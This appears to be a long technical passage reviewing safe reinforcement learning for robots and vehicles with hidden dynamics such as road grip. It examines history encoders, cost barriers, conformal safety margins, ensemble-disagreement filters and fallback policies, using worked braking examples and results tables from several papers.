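Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, is a well-known history encoder. Training takes place in a simulator, where the friction and the robot's centre of mass are known. One network compresses these "privileged" parameters into a short code, which the policy learns to use when choosing actions. A second network learns to estimate the code from recent states and actions, and it replaces the first network on the real robot, where the parameters are unknown.

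Later methods for off-road driving encode the history with transformers. Ward and colleagues point out that history encoders typically need a lot of simulated data as well as privileged parameters, which may not be available.

Even a perfect estimate of the hidden parameters doesn't make a policy safe. In the adaptive shielding experiments, Kwon and colleagues gave their comparison methods the true values of friction, mass and other parameters, but these methods still struggled to combine high reward with low cost.

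### In-context learning with a cost barrier

In-context reinforcement learning includes a growing record of earlier episodes on the same task in the policy's input. The network's parameters stay frozen, and its behaviour changes because the input changes. Safe versions also include past costs in the record and tell the policy how much cost it may incur.

A frozen policy can still choose an action that is likely to exceed this budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a check on each action. An encoder turns the history and the current state into a latent state, from which several cost critics estimate the cost still to come. The check takes the highest estimate, Q(a), and compares it with the remaining budget B. When the set of actions is finite, each one receives the score

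score(a) = π(a) · exp( −max(0, Q(a) − B) )

and the controller picks actions in proportion to their scores. For continuous actions, it samples eight candidates from the policy and scores them by the exponential factor alone.

The table compares this method with its base policy, SCARED, an earlier safe in-context method. The costs are averages per episode. For the two navigation robots, these averages exclude the first episodes, in which the barrier led to higher costs.

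| Task | Cost without barrier | Cost with barrier | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.66 | 0.87 | +46% |
| Four-legged robot | 1.34 | 0.34 | +31% |
| Point robot, from episode 3 | 4.00 | 2.99 | higher early on |
| Car robot, from episode 2 | 2.95 | 2.37 | higher early on |
| Two-legged runner | 1.84 | 0.35 | −39% |

In a separate test across many budgets, the barrier reduced the average cost by only 2% for the point robot and 1% for the car, probably because the high early costs offset much of the later reduction. For the runner, Kwon and colleagues suggest that large prediction errors made the barrier too conservative.

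None of these tasks involved hidden dynamics such as friction. In the dark room and navigation tasks, the agent could not observe the positions of goals and obstacles, and in the other two it could not observe a target speed. An agent without a range sensor can find obstacles by hitting them, which may be acceptable when a collision causes only a scratch, but not when it is a serious crash.

Like the penalties in the glucose filter, the barrier makes harmful actions less likely but does not forbid them. If no budget is left and the policy gives equal probability to two actions, one with a predicted cost of 1 and the other with a predicted cost of 0, the agent still has a 27% chance of choosing the harmful one. Kwon and colleagues found that a strict version performed similarly in most tasks. They proved a bound on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, given the errors of the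 critic and the latent model, but said that the bound does not guarantee safety over a whole run.

### Changing the network during operation

Safe meta-learning updates the network itself. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains starting parameters from which a few gradient steps should be enough to learn a new task. Kwon and colleagues tested a version of MAML with a cost penalty, along with SafeMeta, which calculates a safe update in one step. Each method either failed to reduce cost consistently or gave up too much reward. For the two-legged runner, SafeMeta's average cost was around 6 when the budget was 1.

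Ordinary MAML also did poorly in the experiments by Ward and colleagues. On a simple simulated oscillator, it improved on a model without adaptation by only 4%. With data from the real robot, taking five gradient steps per update made the gradients explode, so they took only one step. They acknowledge that MAML was not designed to learn from one measurement at a time. Ingebrand and colleagues found that MAML predicted the four-legged robot's movements well within the training range, but not outside it.

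Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, limit how fast a latent model may change. After each action, their controller calculates a surprise

S = −log p(o′|z,u)

which is large when the model considered the new observation o′ unlikely, given the latent state z and the control input u. The controller then takes a small gradient step that makes this observation more likely. It also adds a safety margin to each constraint in proportion to S, so an unexpected result makes it more cautious.

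They simulated a system with two state variables whose dynamics changed suddenly at step 300, then repeated the test with slowly changing dynamics and with a drifting sensor. According to the paper, the adaptive controller recovered its accuracy and stayed within the safety limits each time. A fixed model kept making tracking errors, and a robust controller stayed safe but was conservative. The main variable had to follow a wave between −1 and 1, and its safety limits were −3 and 3, so the task itself did not bring the system close to those limits.

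The method's theory and description don't fully agree. In the description, a large surprise speeds up learning, but the theorem that limits changes to the model requires a step size of at most η/(1 + S), where S is the surprise and η is a constant. The largest permitted step at S = 9 is a tenth of that at S = 0. The safety lemma also requires the margin to be at least a bound based on the model's predicted uncertainty, but a margin proportional to surprise can fall below this bound when recent observations happen to match the predictions.

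### Relaxing caution as evidence arrives

An adaptive controller has the least information about the system's dynamics when it starts operating, so Han and Feng make it cautious at first and relax that caution as it collects data. Their encoder turns each transition into a normal distribution over the latent parameter z and multiplies these distributions together, so the combined estimate becomes more certain with every transition.

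The cost critic predicts a distribution of future costs instead of a single average. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines which part of the distribution counts. At η = 0 the controller uses the average cost, and at η = 0.8 it uses the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. If this figure exceeds the limit, the controller adjusts the proposed action to lower it. The expected cost stays within the limit if

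Δ(η) ≥ L · ε(N)

where Δ(η) is the cost saved by the extra caution, ε(N) is the average error in z after N transitions, and L measures how sharply the expected cost changes with z. Han and Feng estimate all three in simulation, then lower η as N grows.

They tested the method on a navigation task with a cost limit of 10 and a driving task with a limit of 20, in which an automated car followed a human-driven one. The test environments differed from those in training but were also simulated. SPiDR is the method that penalises disagreement between simulators.

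| Method | Navigation cost | Navigation reward | Driving cost | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust training | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| One training environment | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |

Only Han and Feng's method met both limits. The robust baseline was trained against disturbed observations, not altered dynamics, so its results are weak evidence about worst-case training over grip or mass. When Han and Feng removed the early caution in a further test on the navigation task, the cost exceeded the limit at first and fell only as the estimate improved.

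### When careful driving reveals nothing

Han and Feng's guarantee assumes that the error ε(N) shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This assumption fails if the controller acts too cautiously to collect informative data. For example, a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² cannot distinguish a grip of 0.8 from one of 0.3.

An adaptive model may still return a precise number. Suppose a function encoder has learned two braking curves, one for each road. When the driver requests a deceleration of 2 m/s², both curves give 2, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data. Practical versions of least squares break such ties by selecting small weights, here one half for each curve. The model then predicts that full braking will slow the car at 5.4 m/s² and stop it from 20 m/s in 37 m. With an obstacle 40 m ahead, this prediction would leave room to delay braking for a moment, although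 the car needs 68 m to stop on the slippery road.

A history encoder has a similar problem. If 10% of the training roads were slippery, an encoder trained to predict grip would output the average of 0.75, which corresponds to a stopping distance of 27 m.

The evidence needed to avoid this mistake is sometimes available. Recursive least squares tracks the uncertainty in the weights, and in this example the uncertainty about the difference between the two weights would not shrink. Ward and colleagues' planner uses only the weights, so a safety filter built on their model would have to account for the uncertainty separately. Han and Feng's method becomes less cautious as it observes more transitions, which is appropriate only if those transitions are as informative as the ones in the calibration runs. Checking for unexpected transitions doesn't help either, because the model predicts gentle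 braking on ice correctly.

Gentle braking does establish a lower bound on grip. If a car has slowed at 2 m/s², the grip is at least 0.2. With 40 m of visible road ahead, and assuming it can brake no harder than it already has, the car can safely drive at up to 12.6 m/s.

### When the evidence comes too late

Ward and colleagues' model took five seconds to adapt to simulated ice, and a car at 20 m/s travels 100 m in that time. If the car brakes gently or not at all during those five seconds, it then needs up to 68 m more to stop. A model with one unknown parameter can learn faster than one with eight, but on a slippery road even a single hard press of the brake comes too late if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s with less than 68 m left.

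In-context learning can be even slower, because the useful evidence may be spread over several episodes. In the point robot's task, costs did not fall below those of the base policy until the third episode. A warehouse robot that sometimes brushes against a shelf can learn this way, but a car on an icy road may crash before it has gathered enough evidence to adapt.

### When the dynamics change

Data from before a change can make an estimate worse. Suppose the cart receives a push of 1 N ten times a second, and the error in each acceleration reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². A worker then increases the cart's mass from 2 to 4 kg. The table shows the estimates from windows of different lengths. The middle column leaves out sensor noise, and the last column gives the range of one standard error once the window contains only data from after the change.

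| Window | Estimated mass half a second after the change | Range after the old data are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readings | 4.0 kg | 3.4 to 4.9 kg |
| 10 readings | 2.7 kg | 3.6 to 4.6 kg |
| 50 readings | 2.1 kg | 3.8 to 4.2 kg |

The long window gives the most accurate estimate when the mass is constant, but after a change it takes five seconds to clear the readings from the old mass. The short window reacts in half a second, but its estimate is always noisy. A forgetting factor involves the same compromise. The weight of a reading halves about every seven steps at a factor of 0.9, and about every 69 steps at 0.99.

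Forgetting can also discard the only useful evidence. Suppose a car brakes hard and then drives gently for a minute, recording ten transitions a second. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 per transition, the data from the hard braking keep only 0.2% of their original weight, even if the road has not changed. The estimate then depends almost entirely on data that contain no information about grip.

Han and Feng's encoder has no forgetting factor and ignores the order of the transitions, so after 500 transitions on dry road, the first 50 on ice would have little influence on its estimate. Their method assumes that the environment stays fixed, and they suggest adding a detector for events such as a sudden shift from dry to icy pavement. The old data could be discarded as soon as the detector was triggered, but a car that brakes only gently could drive a long way on ice without triggering it.

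### Testing the road on purpose

A controller can also take an action to learn about the hidden dynamics. Control engineers call this dual control, because the same action both steers the system and measures it. Choosing such an action is difficult because it must be safe under every value of the hidden parameter that is still possible.

Suppose a car can see 40 m ahead and knows that the grip is either 0.3 or 0.8. It first drives at 15.3 m/s, which lets it stop within 40 m on either road. It then brakes fully for 0.3 seconds, which slows it by 2.4 m/s if the grip is 0.8 and by 0.9 m/s if it is 0.3. If the test shows good grip, the car can speed up to 25.1 m/s. If not, it returns to 15.3 m/s and has lost only a little time.

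One hard braking test is more reliable than two gentle ones. Suppose the measured change in speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the car picks the road condition whose expected change in speed is closer to the measurement. With full braking, it mistakes a slippery road for a good one in about 0.01% of tests. If it commands a deceleration of only 5 m/s², the error rate is 6%, and averaging two such tests lowers it only to about 1.5%.

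A test is safe if it passes the rule that Carr and colleagues' shield applies to every action and the list of possible results is complete. For the car, the list must include the worst grip, skidding in a bend and a driver following too closely.

The guarantee also requires an assumption about how fast the road surface can change, because the test measures the grip under the wheels and the stopping distance depends on the grip ahead. If the car speeds up to 25.1 m/s and the surface then becomes slippery, it needs 107 m to stop but can see only 40 m ahead. Testing more often shortens the distance driven on old information but can't eliminate it.

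Training may not encourage such tests, and SPiDR's penalty discourages them. An in-context policy can learn to explore if exploration raises its reward in later episodes, but a limit on average cost does not make each exploratory action safe. If the latent state is learned, the engineer has no list of possible dynamics to check before a test and must rely on an estimate of how wrong the model's predictions could be.

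## Setting the safety margin and the fallback

A safety filter relies on predictions that can be wrong, so it needs a margin, such as extra distance from obstacles. It also needs a fallback policy for when no proposed action satisfies that margin. Engineers can rarely prove a bound on a learned model's errors, but they can record its past errors and set the margin from those.

### The conformal margin

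Suppose a model has made n predictions and an engineer has recorded the size of each error. The engineer wants a margin Γ that the next error will exceed with probability at most δ. Conformal prediction sorts the recorded errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

q = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − δ) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and δ = 5%, q is 95, so Γ is the 95th smallest error.

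The rule assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds Γ only if it is among the five largest. The argument doesn't require an accurate model, but a poor model gets a large margin.

Lower error rates require more data. At δ = 2%, the list must contain at least 49 errors. With fewer, the position q lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid margin is infinite.

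### Which errors the average hides

Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance without any information about grip. An engineer records 99 stops, ten of them on ice. The model's errors are below 2 m on dry roads and between 30 and 50 m on ice, depending on the car's speed.

The ten icy stops rank 90th to 99th by error, so the 95th smallest error is near the middle of the icy ones, at about 40 m. The error on a new dry-road stop never exceeds this margin, but the error on a new icy stop exceeds it about half the time. Since 10% of stops are on ice, the overall rate is still the promised 5%.

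If only four of the 99 stops had been on ice, they would take places 96 to 99. The margin would then be below 2 m, and every icy stop would exceed it. Only about 4% of all stops would exceed the margin, so the guarantee would still hold.

An engineer who knows which recorded stops were on ice can calculate a separate margin for each surface. Ten icy stops are too few, because a 5% rate needs at least 19. The car would also have to use the icy margin until it had evidence of a better surface.

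The margin depends as much on which actions were recorded as on which roads. A model that assumes good grip predicts gentle stops correctly even on ice, so a margin based on a thousand gentle stops would be tiny. The first emergency stop from 20 m/s on the slippery road would take about 42 m more than the model predicted.

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Exchangeability usually fails in control, because each state depends on the one before and the conditions can change. Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive version of the method in 2021. It replaces δ in the quantile rule with a working rate δ_t and updates this rate after every step:

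δ_t+1 = δ_t + η( δ − miss_t )

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the margin. A step without a miss raises the rate slightly. Adding up T updates gives

(number of misses) / T = δ + ( δ_1 − δ_T+1 ) / (ηT)

While the working rate is below zero, the margin is infinite and no miss can occur, which keeps the last term small. With δ = 2%, η = 0.005 and a starting rate of 2%, misses can make up at most 2.5% of the first 1,000 steps for any sequence of errors.

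The method thus needs no assumption about the order of the errors, but an infinite margin makes the filter reject every action. The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate. Suppose the filter takes its margins from a fixed list of past errors, and a car drives gently for 980 steps without a miss. The working rate rises from 2% to 11.8%, which shrinks the margin. The car then reaches ice, and the next 20 predictions all miss. The working rate returns to 2%, and the average miss rate over the 1,000 steps is exactly 2%. At ten steps a second, however, the margin was too small for two seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 40 m.

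### An adaptive filter, step by step

In their work on adaptive shielding, Kwon and colleagues combine an adaptive conformal margin with a function encoder, the weighted sum of learned curves that a controller fits to recent transitions. For obstacle avoidance, let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the robot must keep. At every step, the filter works as follows:

1. It checks whether h is larger than the most the robot could lose in one step. If so, no action can break the rule on this step, and the policy acts freely. In the tests, this distance was 0.275.
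2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. Each candidate receives the score h(predicted next state) − 2Γ. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and of the obstacle can each be wrong by Γ.
5. The filter picks at random among the candidates with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the candidate with the highest one.

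Suppose the predicted values of h for three candidates are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.09 m, and Γ is 0.06 m. Their scores are 0.18, 0.06 and −0.03, so the filter rejects the third. If Γ grows to 0.16 m, all three scores are negative. The filter then takes the first candidate, even though that candidate failed the check.

The filter predicts only one or two steps ahead, because longer predictions accumulate more error and take longer to calculate. That limits it to systems that can avoid an obstacle at short notice. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a time step of 0.1 s, so a filter that checked only the car's next position would first intervene about 2 m from the obstacle.

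For the first 100 steps of each episode, the filter collects prediction errors and applies no conformal margin, so it is least conservative when little data on the current dynamics is available.

Kwon and colleagues also add a penalty during training. For each action, it multiplies the expected cost of similar actions by the policy's probability of choosing them, then divides by the policy's average expected cost. The penalty lies between −1 and 0, whatever the scale of the costs, and has no effect on a policy that never incurs a cost. An action the policy almost never takes gets a penalty near zero, even if it is dangerous, so the penalty encourages some exploration as well as safety.

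### What the theorem leaves open

Kwon and colleagues bound the long-run share of steps on which the robot breaks the safety rule:

cost rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here ε is the share of steps on which no action has a positive score. On the other steps, the filter finds an action that passes, and that action breaks the rule with probability at most δ. When no action passes, the proof counts the step as a violation, which is the worst case.

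| Share of steps with no passing action (ε) | Bound on the cost rate at δ = 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

The theorem sets no limit on ε. At ε = 1 the bound is 100%, which holds for any controller, so the bound is useful only if the engineer can show that a passing action nearly always exists. For a car 40 m from an obstacle on a slippery road, a one-step check would still pass at first, and the car would run out of passing actions only when it was too close to avoid the obstacle.

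Lowering the error rate δ can weaken the bound, because it widens the margin and fewer actions then pass. If lowering δ from 2% to 1% raises ε from 0 to 5%, the bound rises from 2% to about 6%.

The proof also requires the margin to hold with probability 1 − δ at each step, while the adaptive method controls only how often it holds on average over many steps. The proof assumes that the robot's sensors detect nearby obstacles, so it covers unobserved friction or mass but not a child hidden behind a bus.

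Even at ε = 0, a rate of 2% per step is acceptable only for minor harm. A car with an independent 2% chance of crashing at each step would have an 87% chance of crashing within 100 steps.

### Tests in Safe-Gym

Kwon and colleagues tested the filter in Safe-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Two robots, Point and Car, each had to reach a goal, press buttons, push an object and drive in a circle, without touching hazards or leaving a permitted area. Each episode multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors. The factors ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the tests on new dynamics.

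Each method trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds, and each finished policy ran for 100 episodes. The cost limit was zero and the conformal error rate was 2%. The six baselines, which included RCPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CUP, received the true factors as an input, while the new method had to infer the dynamics. Its function encoder was pretrained on a million recorded transitions.

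On the new dynamics, combining the penalty and the filter consistently came close to the best trade-off between reward and cost. CPO and Saute, which tracks how much of the cost budget remains, also kept costs low but earned less reward. The results appear only as plots. Three of the four tasks also had two extra hazards in these tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new dynamics from the effect of the added hazards.

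The appendix gives numbers for the end of training, when the dynamics were still within the training range. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation when PPO-Lagrangian was the base algorithm and the filter drew ten candidates.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With penalty | With penalty and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 |
| Point, buttons | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 |
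| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 |
| Car, buttons | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| Average | 3.93 | 2.26 | 2.29 |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from one task, Point circle. Adding the filter to the penalty made little difference overall, and the cost was lower without the filter in six of the eight tasks. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the three seeds. Drawing 5, 20 or 50 candidates gave averages between 2.1% and 2.6%, with no consistent trend. Kwon and colleagues explain that large prediction errors can make the scores misleading, so drawing more candidates doesn't reliably lead to a safer choice.

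The gains were even smaller with RCPO as the base algorithm. RCPO alone averaged 1.7%, and the full method averaged between 1.6% and 1.7%, depending on the number of candidates. RCPO's average was already below the theorem's best-case bound of 2%.

Several entries in the table exceed 2%. For the Car robot's goal task, a cost rate of 3.79% means that ε was at least 1.8% if the theorem's assumptions held. Part of the excess may come from the unprotected first 100 steps, and part from margins that were too small more often than planned.

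The extra computation made episodes take only 5% to 45% longer than with RCPO alone, because the first check let the policy act freely on 71% to 93% of steps.

### Why knowing the parameters was not enough

The baselines received the exact friction and mass, so poor estimates of the dynamics can't explain their results. Another experiment by Kwon and colleagues suggests that the cause may be the difficulty of learning to control many kinds of robot at once. They trained six algorithms with fixed factors, then with factors that changed every episode and were given to each policy as inputs. For the Point robot, the combined reward fell from 25.9 to 16.5 and the cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

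A policy that receives a friction value of 0.3 still has to learn how to act at that value, and it must do the same for many combinations of five factors within the same 2 million steps. In the tests on new dynamics, the inputs were also outside the training range. A network trained only on factors up to 1.7 has no examples of how to respond to 2.2.

The cost limit of zero also means that, in algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the multiplier can never fall, because it falls only when the cost is below the limit and a cost can't be negative. If λ rises quickly, the policy may give up reward to avoid any risk, but if it rises slowly, violations continue for longer. Kwon and colleagues found that RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian were sensitive to how quickly λ rose, and chose the setting with the best trade-off.

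The paper describes performance with the true parameters as an upper limit for any method that infers the dynamics from history. That is correct for an ideal learner, but in the paper's comparison, policies given the function encoder's weights sometimes did better than policies given the true values. A fairer test of the filter would give the same filter and penalty to policies that know the true parameters.

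### Calibrating a filter that can't tell full from empty

The rice-pouring robot described earlier has a prediction gap because its camera shows a spill but not whether the opaque bottle is full. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to make the robot's filter cautious enough to accept at most 12% of the movements that cause a spill. They collected 50 pours that had ended in a spill, noted the highest failure probability that the world model had predicted for each one, and used these values to set the filter's threshold.

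The quantile rule puts the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 probabilities. The threshold was 0.02 for the model with only a camera and 0.24 for the model that also had a touch sensor. The camera-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more, because its model had given such low probabilities to real spills.

They tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles. When a filter rejected a movement, the robot held still.

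| Filter | Full bottles that spilled | Empty bottles it allowed the robot to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, so calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the other one, but only by stopping 82% of harmless pours. The camera-only filter allowed nearly the same share of full and empty bottles, which suggests it had almost no information about which bottles were full.

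A filter without any sensor could meet the same target by accepting 12% of all movements at random, because it would then accept 12% of the dangerous ones. A margin can therefore limit how often one type of error occurs, but it can't supply information that the observations lack.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of accepted pours that spill. In this test, where half the bottles were full, the camera-only filter accepted 16 pours, and 7 of them (44%) spilled. With the touch sensor, the filter accepted 37 pours, and 7 of them (19%) spilled.

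Exchangeability is plausible here because the robot, the bottle and the pouring policy stayed the same. A new policy that tilts the bottle faster would need a new set of spills for calibration. Spilled rice is easy to clean up, but recording 50 failures would be much harder to justify with a car or a patient.

### Margins from disagreement between models

A conformal margin that adapts during operation responds to errors only after they occur. Another approach is to train several models separately and compare their predictions before acting. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little.

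*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this to correct a weakness of filters built on world models. In one example, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place outside. A filter relying on this prediction would let the car drive in.

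Their method trains five or ten networks to predict the next latent state. Network k outputs a normal distribution f_k, and the disagreement between them is

u = H( average of all f_k ) − average of all H(f_k)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, their average is that same distribution and u is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the average is wide and u is large. The measure is meant to detect missing training data and to ignore ordinary randomness.

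The filter's margin function then becomes

min( ℓ(z), κ(τ − u) )

where ℓ(z) is the score of the failure classifier, τ is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. The result is negative when the model recognises a failure or when u exceeds τ. Reachability analysis treats both cases as failures, so the filter learns to steer away before it reaches them.

Seo and colleagues set τ by conformal prediction on recorded runs that the models had not trained on. They calculate one value per run instead of one per step, because the steps within a run depend on each other. The guarantee limits how often the filter falsely flags familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. Kim and colleagues could limit the more dangerous mistake in the rice calibration only because they had real spills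 to calibrate on.

The filter's accuracy depends heavily on τ. With the calibrated threshold, a filter for a simulated car recognised 95% of unsafe states, although its training data contained no failures. Raising τ by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Lowering τ by 0.3 increased it only to 96%, and reduced the share of safe states recognised as safe from 93% to 85%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

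| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and variance of the networks' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding u reduced failures by a third compared with a filter that avoided only known failures, and the arm still completed more tasks. The variance-based filter had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 failures from a real game of Jenga, in which a robot arm had knocked over the tower. The tower fell less often with the disagreement-based filter than with the filter for known failures.

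### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models does not reveal a hidden variable that is missing from all their inputs. Suppose five networks have trained only on dry roads and receive speed, distance and braking force. On ice these inputs look the same as on a dry road, so all five confidently predict a short stopping distance. Their predictions barely differ, so the filter adds no extra safety margin.

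Including icy roads in the training data does not solve this. Every network then learns the same mixture of short and long stops, just as separately trained cost critics learn the same average risk, so u stays near zero. The measure is designed to exclude ordinary randomness, and it counts the unknown grip as part of that randomness.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty and that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions. They also say their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the filter as a whole. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur.

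More networks of the same kind would not help, but an engineer who knows which surface each recording comes from could train a separate network for each surface. The networks' predictions for hard braking would differ, as those of simulators with different grip values do in SPiDR, and the filter could plan for the longest predicted stopping distance.

Real prediction errors can also expose a mistake that all the models share. If the car brakes hard on ice and barely slows down, the error is large even though the networks' predictions agreed, and a conformal margin based on recent errors will grow. The larger margin helps with later stops, but it may come too late to prevent a crash during this one.

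### What the fallback policy must do

A margin only determines when the fallback policy takes over. To keep the system safe, the fallback must work from the state in which it takes over, and it faces the same hidden dynamics as the policy it replaces. If Θ contains every value of the hidden parameter that is still possible, the filter should accept an action only if

min over θ in Θ, min over t: h(s_t) ≥ 0

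where s_t are the states that follow if the controller takes the action once and the fallback then takes over under the value θ.

For a car at 20 m/s, the obvious fallback is full braking, which takes up to 68 m to stop the car. If the filter checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks, so the filter must start braking at least 70 m before the obstacle. Starting at 40 m is enough on dry roads but too late on slippery ones.

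Full braking has the advantage that the car does the same thing on every road. Only the distance at which it must start braking depends on the grip. A fallback that chooses its actions from an estimate of the dynamics is riskier, because a wrong estimate may be why the car needs the fallback.

Many learned filters choose a fallback with the same model they use to detect danger, so an error in the model can affect both. The adaptive filter in Safe-Gym uses the same predictions to pick the best of the candidates it has just rejected. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the camera-only filter's fallback came from the same flawed world model and usually left the pan on the hotplate.

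The fallback must also end in a state that stays safe. Holding still was a suitable fallback for the robot with the bottle, provided it stopped before the rice began to flow. For the robot with the pan, holding still overheats the wax. A stopped car may be safe at the side of a road but not in the middle of a motorway, and a drone can't hover after its battery runs out.

Ordinary test runs provide little information about the fallback, because it takes over rarely and in unusual states. The engineer should test it separately, starting from those states and setting the hidden parameters to their worst values. In the car example, that means braking from 20 m/s at exactly 68 m on the most slippery surface, with the longest brake delay.

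### A fixed worst-case margin or an adaptive one

A fixed margin that allows for a grip of 0.3 works from the first second, but it limits a car that can see 40 m ahead to 15.3 m/s. The car then takes 65 seconds to cover each kilometre, even on a dry road where it could drive at 25.1 m/s and take 40 seconds.

An adaptive margin can recover most of that time. But if the car misclassifies the slippery road as a good one, it approaches the obstacle at 25.1 m/s and, even with full braking from 40 m, hits it at 19.8 m/s (71 km/h). Whether saving 25 seconds per kilometre justifies that risk depends on how reliably the car recognises the surface.

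An adaptive conformal margin widens after misses, so it suits systems that can tolerate a few, such as a small robot that might brush against a hazard or a robot arm that might spill some rice. When the first miss can kill someone, the margin has to be wide enough from the start.

The two approaches can work together if the margin shrinks only when evidence rules out a hidden value. Let Θ_t contain the values that are still possible at time t, and let m(θ) be the margin that a value θ requires. The filter then uses

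margin at time t = max over θ in Θ_t of m(θ)

This margin starts out equal to the fixed worst-case margin. If the car slows at 5 m/s² during a braking test, every grip value below 0.51 drops out of the set, and the car can rely on stopping from 20 m/s within 40 m. An hour of gentle driving leaves this margin wide but might shrink one based on recent prediction errors. Excluded values must return to the set as the evidence ages, because the next stretch of road may be icy.

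This rule requires a list of hidden values and a margin for each. An engineer can write these down for grip or mass, but not for a latent state learned from camera images. In that case, the engineer has to rely on calibration data that include the dangerous conditions and on a fallback that doesn't depend on identifying which of those conditions applies.
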